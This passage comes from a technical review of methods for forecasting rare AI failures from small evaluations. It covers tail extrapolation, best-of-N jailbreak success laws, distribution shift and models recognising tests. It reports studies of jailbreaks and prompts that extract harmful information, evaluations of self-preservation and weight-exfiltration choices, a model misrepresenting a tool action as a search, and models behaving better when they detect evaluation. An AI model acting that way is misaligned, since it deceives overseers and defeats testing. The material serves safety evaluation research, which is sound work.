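- **The probability of one fixed sentence** that contains the harmful information. This is cheap to compute but ignores other wordings.
- **The probability of a key word** in that sentence, given the words before it. This is just as cheap and usually much higher, but it describes an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

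The log-normal method, a baseline for the Gumbel-tail method, fits a normal distribution to all M elicitation scores and calculates the expected maximum from it. It uses more data than the Gumbel-tail method, but ordinary prompts largely determine the tail of the fitted distribution.

Jones and colleagues first used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the fixed sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had trained them. The average absolute error was 1.7 powers of ten for the Gumbel-tail method (a factor of about 50 in either direction) and 2.4 for the baseline (a factor of about 250).

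The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Overestimating is safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten unless the other 28% were very poor. Even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The average absolute difference between forecast and actual probabilities was below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the probability of any one exact sentence is usually tiny. A forecast of 10⁻⁸ for a true probability of 10⁻⁴ would have an absolute error of about 0.0001.

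Increasing the evaluation size from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by only 0.08. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

### Frequency and aggregate risk

The second test was to forecast the fraction of prompts on which the key word's probability exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only where fewer than one prompt in M exceeded the threshold, since a developer could estimate higher frequencies by counting. The Gumbel-tail method's average error was 0.80 orders of magnitude, a factor of about six. The baseline's average error was 3.66 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,500, and increased as the evaluation grew.

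The baseline does so badly here because a normal distribution's tail gets steeper as the score rises, so a moderate underestimate of a high quantile becomes a huge underestimate of how many prompts exceed it. Averaging the logarithms of the Gumbel-tail forecasts from 1,000 random evaluation sets roughly halved the error, to 0.38. A developer with only one evaluation set can't do this, but the improvement suggests that much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the evaluation.

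For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts and scored the probability of the fixed sentence. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The largest deployments are a weaker test than their size suggests, because the researchers had at most 100,000 different prompts per substance and drew from them with replacement. A deployment of 500,000 therefore contained many repeats and no prompt rarer than those in the original collection. They note that sampling this way slightly underestimates the true risk.

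The table gives the average errors for all of their main forecasts, in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of prompts above a key-word threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk of the fixed sentence (M = 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a harmful reply, by sampling | 0.17 | not available |
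| Fraction of prompts above a threshold, by sampling | 0.76 | not available |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fraction of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors in different rows are not directly comparable because they depend on how small the true values are. For example, if the true and forecast probabilities both lie between 0.1 and 1, the error can't exceed one order of magnitude.

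### Sampled replies

A fixed sentence poorly represents what a user might receive, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key word anywhere. They used 10,000 prompts and sampled 100 replies to each, or 500 replies when fewer than ten prompts had produced the key word. They left out substances for which the highest elicitation probability among the first 100 prompts was 0.5 or more, because a developer would see the problem without a forecast.

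The ten highest scores often lay close to a line, though not for every substance. The average error in the forecast of the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Many prompts produced no key word in any sampled reply, which left too little data for the log-normal baseline. A simpler forecast, that the deployment's highest probability would equal the evaluation's, had an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

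In some trials, every evaluation prompt had a probability below 0.5 but at least one deployment prompt had one above 0.5. The method correctly forecast a probability above 0.5 in 75% of these trials, which is encouraging for developers who want an early warning. However, this figure doesn't measure false alarms, because it counts only deployments that crossed the threshold. False alarms are a concern because the method tends to forecast too high.

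These forecasts also covered a shorter range. The largest simulated deployment had 10,000 prompts, at most 100 times the size of the evaluation. In the other experiments, N was at most about three orders of magnitude above M. Jones and colleagues stopped there because checking a forecast requires scoring the deployment prompts, and scoring billions of them would be prohibitively expensive. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line across six orders of magnitude, although the ten scores that determine it cover only one.

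The amount of sampling may be easier to reduce, because only the ten highest scores affect the forecast. A developer could stop sampling early from prompts whose scores are unlikely to be in the top ten.

### Misaligned answers

Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts on prompts not designed as attacks. They gave a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. A two-option question followed each system prompt, for example whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown. There were 41 questions on seeking power, 33 on self-preservation and 33 on copying the model's weights or other important information to an outside location. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned option.

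For individual questions, the Gumbel-tail method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the average error rose to 0.14, not far below the baseline's 0.18.

When the score combined ten questions, using their mean, geometric mean or lowest probability, the Gumbel-tail method no longer had a smaller average difference than the baseline (0.07 against 0.06). It was still better on a logarithmic scale, at 0.10 against 0.14.

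The method also forecast what fraction of system prompts would make the misaligned option the more likely one, in cases where no evaluation prompt had done so. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were synthetic and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

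### Choosing where to search for failures

A forecast can help compare two options even when its absolute values are poor. Red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model fail, can use either a cheap model or an expensive one to write their prompts. Jones and colleagues asked whether the method could identify the better choice for a fixed budget. In one comparison, the budget covered 50,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku or 5,000 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After scoring 100 to 1,000 prompts from each, the red-teamer forecasts which option will find the prompt with the higher elicitation probability.

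Across 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size, the forecast chose correctly 63% of the time, a modest improvement on the 54% from always choosing the model that won more often. Many of the comparisons were nearly tied, and a wrong choice in those cases matters little. When the two highest probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that it tended to overestimate slightly, and more so with longer extrapolations. This makes the comparison less reliable because the cheaper model's forecast always extends further.

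### Power laws in repeated attempts

The Gumbel-tail method followed an earlier power law for repeated attacks. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 harmful requests and tried each one again and again with small random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitalization, until the model complied. They found that the fraction of requests that had succeeded after t attempts roughly followed

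−log(success rate) = c × t^(−d),

where c and d are constants. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A power law through these two points gives about 62% after 1,000.

The law, fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text, or 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

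*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law from differences between requests. Suppose each request has its own probability θ of succeeding on any one attempt. The probability that it has not succeeded after t attempts is (1 − θ)^t. If θ varies across requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, the average of this probability is roughly proportional to t^(−α) for large t. When most requests have succeeded, −log(success rate) is close to the fraction that have not, which gives the power law that Hughes and colleagues observed.

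Feng and colleagues' most accurate forecast takes the fraction of requests still unbroken after a small number of attempts and scales it down by this law. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast is that 0.4 × 10^(−0.3), or about 20%, will be unbroken after 1,000. In experiments with three attacks, two models and two automated judges, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

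A simple alternative, which treats each request's observed success rate in the first 100 attempts as its true θ, had an average error of 12.04 points. It tends to forecast too low because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding. This comparison doesn't show how much the new method improves on the power-law fit of Hughes and colleagues. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that repeated attempts follow a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

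These laws resemble the Gumbel-tail forecast mathematically, but they depend on the opposite end of the distribution. After many attempts, the requests still unbroken are those with the lowest success probabilities, so the exponent α depends on them, while Q(N) depends on the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The attack studies also test the same requests throughout, whereas a deployment forecast has to cover prompts the developer has never seen.

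### Tests on other prompts

Angell and colleagues forecast the probability that at least one of N unseen prompts has an elicitation probability above a threshold. If a fraction F of prompts lies at or below the threshold, that probability is 1 − F^N. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts, using a method that takes less compute to measure small elicitation probabilities. Their forecasts reliably matched the results on the other 70%, which served as the deployment set. This was a fairly easy test, since the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The full set also contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets.

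Schwarzer and Niekum applied the Gumbel-tail method to messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They selected prompts that the dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them.

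In one set of 2,300 prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the 50 highest of 250 evaluation scores and extended it to the other 2,050 prompts. The forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set. They chose this set to illustrate a large error, and it had the ninth-largest underestimate of 40. Jones and colleagues had mostly found overestimates, but their prompts for each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, while the WildChat prompts came from many users.

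## Why does extrapolation go wrong on the same distribution?

A forecast from the highest evaluation scores can be badly wrong even when the evaluation and deployment tasks come from the same distribution. Extrapolation works only if the tail is log-linear, meaning that the log of the survival function keeps falling along a straight line out to one task in N, and if the evaluation includes the kinds of task that have the highest scores in deployment. Drawing tasks at random from the deployment distribution doesn't guarantee the second condition, because a kind of task can be common enough to appear among N deployment tasks but too rare to appear among M evaluation tasks.

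### The parts of the error

Schwarzer and Niekum measure rarity by depth, the negative log of the survival function. A score that one task in 1,000 exceeds has a depth of log 1,000, or 6.9, and Q(N) is the score at depth log N. If the tail is log-linear, a plot of score against depth is a straight line. Let s be the slope of this plot at depth log M, close to the highest evaluation score. It gives the rise in score when tasks become e times (about 2.7 times) rarer. The forecast minus the highest deployment score is then

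sZ + C − G + a remainder,

so a positive total means that the forecast was too high.

The rank term, sZ, is noise in the highest scores and is present even when both conditions hold. The curvature term, C, comes from a bend in the tail. The occupancy term, G, is how much a kind of task missing from the evaluation raises the highest deployment score. Z has the same distribution for every model, while s, C and G depend on the model.

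### Noise in the highest scores

On a perfectly log-linear tail, the forecast of Q(N) would be exact if the developer knew the true depth of each evaluation score. The Gumbel-tail method instead estimates the depth by assuming that a fraction i/(M + 1) of tasks, called the plotting position, score above the i-th highest. The true fraction is random. The fraction of tasks that outscore a randomly chosen task is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores, so Z doesn't depend on the model.

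The position i/(M + 1) is correct on average as a fraction, but the line uses its logarithm, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. The mean depth of the i-th highest score is actually

1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/M.

For M = 44, the expected depth (the negative log of the exceedance probability) of the highest score is 4.37, but the plotting position puts it at log 45, or 3.81. For the tenth-highest score, the expected depth is 1.54 and the plotting position gives 1.50. The method therefore places the ten scores in too narrow a range of depths, which makes the line through them too steep.

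The direction of the regression raises the forecast further. The method regresses log survival on the score and then solves for the score. Unless the points lie exactly on a line, this makes the score rise more steeply with depth than regressing the score on log survival would. Reading the line at depth log N lowers the forecast, because the highest of N scores has a mean depth about 0.58 greater than log N.

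Schwarzer and Niekum calculate these effects for M = 44, N = 891 and k = 10, where k is the number of top scores used to fit the line. In units of s, the plotting positions add 1.08 to the forecast, the direction of the regression adds 0.50, and the reading depth subtracts 0.58. On an exponential tail, the average forecast is therefore too high by s, about right for a deployment 2.7 times as large.

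This bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. At k = 10 and large M, it is 0.79s when N is ten times M, 1.53s when N is 100 times M, and 2.26s when N is 1,000 times M. With a bias of 2.26s, the forecast would be right for a deployment nearly ten times as large as the real one.

The random scatter is larger than the bias. In the example with 44 evaluation tasks, the standard deviation of the error is about 3.1s, so many forecasts are too low even though the average forecast is too high. Part of this scatter arises because the highest score in deployment is random. No forecast based on the same ten scores could remove that part, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that the best possible forecast from those scores would only halve the mean squared error.

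### Plotting positions without the bias

The positions (i − 0.44)/(M + 0.12), which Gringorten proposed in 1963, remove most of the bias. They put the highest of 44 scores at a depth of 4.37, almost exactly its mean depth. The remaining bias is −0.18s in the example and between −0.42s and 0.20s across 49 combinations of k and N/M.

Schwarzer and Niekum also derive two exact corrections. A developer can keep the positions i/(M + 1) and read the line at a smaller depth, which in the example means setting the survival to about 2.1/N instead of 1/N. Or they can start from the mean depths, spread them around their average by a factor that depends on k (1.087 for k = 10), and read the line at the mean depth of the highest deployment score, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Both corrections give a rank term with mean zero for every continuous distribution and every M and N, and both reduce the mean squared error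 in the example by about 30%.

The developer can avoid recalculating the correction for each k by instead regressing the scores on their mean depths and reading the line at the mean depth of the highest deployment score. The rank term then has mean zero for every k. In the original regression, no set of positions gives a mean of zero for every k.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that the upward bias errs on the side of caution but is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on k, N/M and the tail. They say a developer can add a margin to an accurate forecast instead. But correcting the positions alone can make the forecast worse. If a bend in the tail or a missing kind of task already makes the forecast too low, removing the upward bias lowers it further.

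### Bends in the tail

Curvature makes a straight-line forecast too high if scores rise more slowly with depth than the line does, and too low if they rise more quickly. Normally distributed scores rise more slowly. One task in 100 scores above 2.33 and one in 1,000 above 3.09. A line through these two points predicts that one task in 100,000 will score above 4.62, but the true threshold is 4.26. Only about one task in 500,000 scores above 4.62.

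With lognormal scores, which are the exponentials of normal ones, the forecast is too low instead of too high. The same two quantiles become 10.2 and 22.0, so the line predicts 45 for one task in 100,000, while the true value is 71. The tasks and their ranking are the same in both cases, so a developer's choice of scale for the risk score can determine the direction of the error.

For normal and lognormal scores, the tail gets straighter at greater depths, so C shrinks relative to the rank term as M grows, but the improvement can be slow. A standard measure of the bend is the second derivative of the score with respect to depth, divided by the slope. For lognormal scores, it falls only from 0.21 at one task in 1,000 to 0.16 at one in a million.

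For Pareto scores, whose survival function is x^(−α), the score at depth y is e^(y/α), and the ratio of bend to slope is 1/α at every depth. For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the score at depth y is 1 − e^(−y), and the ratio is −1 at every depth. In both cases the bend never becomes small relative to the slope, so the remainder stays about as large as the rank term however large the evaluation is.

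Schwarzer and Niekum simulated these cases with M = 5,000, N = 50,000 and k = 10. The remainder was within 0.05s of zero for exponential and lognormal scores, about −0.7s for Pareto scores, and 5.65s for uniform scores. The uniform error is large in units of s but small in practice, because the slope s at one task in 5,000 is only 0.0002. Even the total error of about 12s makes the forecast only about 0.0025 too high.

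### Kinds of task missing from the evaluation

In Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld, trap layouts have a frequency of 0.00154. The probability that an evaluation of 96 layouts misses them all while a deployment of 1,920 contains at least one is

(1 − 0.00154)^96 × [1 − (1 − 0.00154)^1920] ≈ 0.86 × 0.95 ≈ 0.82.

If the evaluation includes no layouts with traps, the forecast describes only layouts without them. Suppose the highest regret in the deployment is 0.4 among layouts without traps and 1.5 among those with traps. Even a perfect forecast for the trap-free layouts would then be too low by 1.1. This gap, G, is the highest regret overall minus the highest regret among trap-free layouts. If every layout with traps had regret below 0.4, G would be zero. G is never negative, so a missing kind of task can only bias the forecast downwards.

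A somewhat larger evaluation can make the forecast erratic. An evaluation of about 650 layouts would contain one trap layout on average, and the line would depend heavily on whether it contained none, one or two. For example, if the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1 and the highest score is 0, the forecast for a deployment 20 times as large is 3. If the highest score were 5 instead, the same regression would forecast about 14. The line describes trap layouts properly only when nearly all of the top ten scores come from them. At a rate of one trap per 650 layouts, that takes an evaluation much larger than 6,500 layouts.

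### Toxic prompts from WildChat

Schwarzer and Niekum built the gridworld so that the evaluation would usually miss the traps, but the WildChat forecasts described earlier were also too low. Those forecasts were for the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models, used as released, they drew 200 random evaluation and deployment sets at each of several sizes from 85,601 distinct prompts.

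With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at one or more deployment sizes. The table gives the median ratio of the highest probability in the deployment to the forecast, at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth.

| Qwen3 model | Actual ÷ forecast | Gemma 3 model | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
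| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | – | – |

These are the worst median errors for each model, so they overstate how far off a forecast would be at a typical size. They also come from different deployment sizes, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Neither family shows a steady trend with model size. An evaluation of 44 prompts is also very small for this method. If the line uses the ten highest scores, it covers almost a quarter of the evaluation, which is too large a share to call a tail.

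More prompts did not always solve the problem. For the set of 2,300 prompts described earlier, with 250 for evaluation, the root-mean-square error over 200 random splits was 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the large error was not due to one unlucky split.

### How the same method can forecast too high

On other scores from WildChat, the forecasts were mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum tested five scores with M = 5,000, N = 50,000 and k = 10. The average error was 1.85s for reply length, 2.46s for a toxicity classifier's score, 0.83s for the reply's average negative log-probability per token, and 0.35s for the probability of a harmful first word. Only the reply's total negative log-probability was forecast too low on average, with an error of −0.66s. The rank term alone would give an average error of 0.79s for each of the five scores.

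They suggest that several of these scores have a ceiling that the deployment's highest score approaches but the evaluation's top ten do not. The line then continues past the ceiling. They call this reverse occupancy, and uniform scores behave similarly in their simulation. The evidence for it is limited because their estimates of how much error came from curvature and from the remainder changed considerably with the range of scores used to measure the curvature, although the total error did not.

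The direction of the error can also change with the size of the evaluation. For the harmful first word, the average error was −2.53s with 1,000 evaluation prompts, 0.35s with 5,000 and 3.38s with 25,000. Each deployment was ten times as large as the evaluation. So if a forecast is too low at one evaluation size, the forecast at the next size won't necessarily be too low.

This may explain why Jones and colleagues found mostly overestimates while the WildChat forecasts were too low. The rank term is positive on average and grows with the length of the extrapolation, as their overestimates did. Prompts that one model writes from a single template probably include few rare kinds with much higher scores, so G would usually be small. WildChat's prompts are more varied, so a large G or an upward bend could more easily outweigh the rank term. Neither paper tested both collections on the same model,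 so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### How many scores to fit

Fitting the line to more of the top scores makes it less noisy but extends the fit into the ordinary part of the distribution, where the slope may be different. For an exactly log-linear tail and a deployment about eight times as large as the evaluation, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that using 50 top scores instead of 10 cuts the expected squared error from 0.74 to 0.16, relative to the squared spread of the scores involved, and using 200 cuts it to 0.06. They therefore used 50 scores on the sets of 2,300 WildChat prompts.

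On a curved tail, increasing k can make the extrapolation worse. For reply length, with N ten times M, the average error changed with k as the rank term predicts, crossing zero near k = 80 and reaching −1.5s at k = 500. For the average negative log-probability per token, the average error rose from 1.1s at k = 10 to 6.7s at k = 500, which has been attributed to curvature.

Trying several values of k is therefore a quick check on the forecast. If the forecast changes steadily in one direction as k grows, the tail probably bends. If it fluctuates without a trend, the cause is more likely to be noise in the highest scores. Neither result gives any information about kinds of task that are missing from the evaluation.

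### Scores estimated from a few replies

So far, each evaluation score has been exact. When a developer estimates elicitation probabilities by sampling replies, the highest estimates are partly due to unlucky samples. Suppose all 1,000 evaluation prompts have an elicitation probability of 0.01, and the developer samples 100 replies to each. About 18 prompts will show four or more failures, so the ten highest estimates will probably all be at least 0.04. Extending a line through them would give even higher probabilities for a larger deployment, although the true maximum is 0.01.

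Sampling also hides some of the riskiest tasks. In one gridworld experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum ranked layouts by the agent's average return over sampled runs. Only about 16% of the layouts that truly belonged in the top k appeared there with one run per layout, compared with 68% with 32 runs.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge such noise in their own sampled estimates. A developer could sample new replies to the highest-ranked prompts and estimate those prompts' scores from the new replies alone. This would remove the upward bias from selecting prompts that scored high by chance, but it would still miss prompts that the first round had ranked too low.

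### Checking the fit of the tail

The evaluation scores provide a partial check on whether the tail is log-linear. A quantile–quantile plot compares each observed score with the score that the fitted distribution predicts at the same rank, so a good fit puts the points near the diagonal. An exceedance plot shows the observed and fitted survival functions on a logarithmic scale. For the Gumbel-tail method, this is the plot of the fitted line. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (Mackay, Richards and Jonathan, 2026) notes that putting both axes of a quantile–quantile plot on an exponential scale makes differences in the upper tail easier to see. It also warns that comparing candidate models by likelihood shows which fits better, but not whether any fits well.

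Small evaluations make a bend hard to detect. In the normal example, the curve between one task in 100 and one in 1,000 departs from a straight line by only about 0.02 at its midpoint. The highest of 1,000 normal scores has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so noise would hide the bend. Yet when the line is extended to one task in 100,000, it is 0.35 too high.

A good overall fit can also hide poor fits for some groups of tasks. If a model of the tail predicts scores that are too high for one topic and too low for another, the errors may cancel when a developer plots all prompts together. Mackay and colleagues propose two plots for models whose tail varies with other variables, which for prompts could include topic or type of attack. Their standardised tail plot puts the tails of all groups on one scale, with uncertainty bounds that hardly depend on the number of observations in a group.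 Their normalised residual plot shows how unusual the difference between model and data is at each rank. They do not address how to choose the threshold above which to fit the tail, which is the equivalent of choosing k.

These plots can reveal a topic whose scores the line fits badly, but only if the evaluation contains enough prompts on it. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to test and refine the forecast during deployment, when new scores extend further into the tail. A kind of task missing from the evaluation could then appear as scores far above the line, but only after users have started sending it.

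## What if deployment differs from the evaluation?

A forecast can be wrong by any amount if deployment contains a dangerous kind of task, even an extremely rare one, that the evaluation source lacks. The forecasts described so far assume that evaluation and deployment tasks come from the same distribution. In practice, users change what they send, models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and a single cause can trigger many failures at once.

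### Why tails are more fragile than averages

Suppose regrets lie between 0 and 1, and one deployment task in a million is of a new kind. The new tasks can raise the average regret by at most 0.000001. But in a deployment of more than a million tasks, they can raise Q(N), the score that one task in N exceeds, to 1.

If the score has no upper bound, a difference between deployment and evaluation can change Q(N) by any amount. Suppose evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and deployment scores do too, except that one task in a million is new and dangerous and scores 50 points higher than it otherwise would.

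| | Evaluation source | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.00000 | 1.00005 |
| Score that one task in 1,000 exceeds | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Score that one task in 100,000 exceeds | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Score that one task in 2 million exceeds | 14.5 | 50.7 |
| Score that one task in 10 million exceeds | 16.1 | 52.3 |

The change is very small by two standard measures of the difference between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of how much more likely each score is in deployment than in the evaluation source, is about 0.000035. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.00005.

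Schwarzer and Niekum's Proposition 5 proves that a small KL divergence and a small Wasserstein distance can't guarantee a small gap in the tail. For any gap D, any positive limit on the two measures, and every large enough N, they construct two distributions that satisfy the limit but whose values of Q(N) differ by at least D. The evaluation scores are again exponential, so their Q(N) is log N. In deployment, a fraction 2/N of tasks comes from a copy of the distribution shifted up by log N + D. At least two tasks in N then score above log N + D, so the deployment's Q(N) is at least that high. The KL divergence is at most (3/N) log(1 + 2e^D), and the Wasserstein distance is at most 2(log N + D)/N. Both approach zero as N grows. For a billion tasks and a gap of 100, both are below 4 × 10⁻⁷.

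The result undermines the argument that a forecast must be accurate because the evaluation and deployment prompts look almost the same. It doesn't rule out extremely cautious forecasts or imply that every forecast fails at a particular deployment size.

A less extreme shift can also make forecasts considerably worse. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a language model had instructions never to reveal a password, and each prompt tried to extract it. When the evaluation contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

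### Users and attackers adapt

The tasks a policy receives depend partly on the policy itself. People ask more of a model once they learn what it can do, and attackers repeat the attacks that work.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a similar feedback loop, in which an agent plans with a learned model of its environment. In one example, the agent makes 20 two-way choices in a row. Every sequence of choices except one earns a reward with probability 1/2, and the model predicts this correctly. The exception earns the reward with probability 1/4, but the model predicts 3/4. Random choices during training reach that sequence about once in a million runs, so the model's average error is tiny. But the agent then picks that sequence every time, because the model predicts the highest reward for it. An attacker who searches for the most effective prompt can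 likewise routinely trigger a weakness that would otherwise appear once in a million prompts.

Williams and colleagues measured how much changes in ordinary users' prompts affected their forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 reply to old conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and later to conversations from its own deployment. The difference between the two misbehaviour rates gives the effect of the change in prompts. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, this effect alone would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

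The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which are easier to fix than changes in what users ask.

These results are encouraging for fairly common misbehaviour, but they provide little evidence about the tail. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's limit as behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. By Proposition 5, a shift in prompts that hardly affects such rates could still greatly change Q(N) for a billion messages. Old conversations also can't include attacks that people invent for the new model.

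### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it infers that someone is testing it, even if the prompts are the same as in deployment. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, while signs that it recognized the evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from this awareness. The 2.2-point increase is too small to explain most of the drop, unless the model often recognized tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

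Later measurements vary widely:

- **GPT-5** showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. In 48% it reasoned about how the environment would grade it.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** mentioned being in an evaluation in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, a figure that *The Evaluation Differential* takes from Anthropic's system card.
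- **GPT-5.6 Sol**, released in July 2026, mentioned an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast.

All of these figures depend on what the model writes down. The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognizes fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

Asking a model directly gives much higher recognition rates. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, it classified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In the worst case, a model would misbehave at a fixed rate on tasks it classified as real and never on tasks it classified as tests. If it classified 98.9% of evaluation tasks and 5.38% of deployment tasks as tests, the evaluation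 would underestimate the deployment rate of misbehavior by a factor of about 86. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, and a model that can identify tests when asked does not necessarily behave differently during them.

Measurements of evaluation awareness also depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model used to produce the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change the ranking of models. A prompt that measured awareness well in one model could do no better than chance in another.

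Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mentions of testing fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The intervention may have disrupted the model in other ways, so reduced awareness might not explain the whole increase.

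A larger evaluation doesn't solve this problem. If the model recognizes every test, more prompts only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

### Failures with a shared cause

A correct average failure rate can still mislead us about the worst day. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which fails on 0.1% of days. If they fail independently, the company should expect one failure a day. Suppose instead that a shared condition, such as a misleading instruction sent to all of them, occurs on 0.2% of days, and that each agent fails with probability 0.5 on those days and never fails otherwise. The average is still one failure a day, but on the days when the condition occurs, 500 agents fail on average.

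| On a given day | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.8% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of 400 or more | Practically zero | 1 in 500 |

The aggregate-risk formula of Jones and colleagues multiplies the prompts' chances of a safe answer, which assumes that failures are independent. Here it would give a 63% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance under the shared cause is 0.2%. It would also not account for the possibility of several hundred failures at once.

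Testing all 1,000 agents on one day provides only one trial of the shared condition. By the 3/M rule, it takes about 1,500 clean days, or 1.5 million agent runs, to show with 95% confidence that the condition occurs on less than 0.2% of days. Testing agents separately would give the right average but no information about clusters.

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one attack. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 1%, the expected number would have been about 12, and the chance of 700 joining less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A low failure rate measured on isolated agents therefore does not rule out an event like this, in which something raises the probability for many agents at once.

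### Replaying real traffic

Replaying real conversations makes an evaluation more like deployment and removes most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. By contrast, OpenAI built some of its standard tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

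Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the software after the model's release. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the categories that the deliberately hard prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

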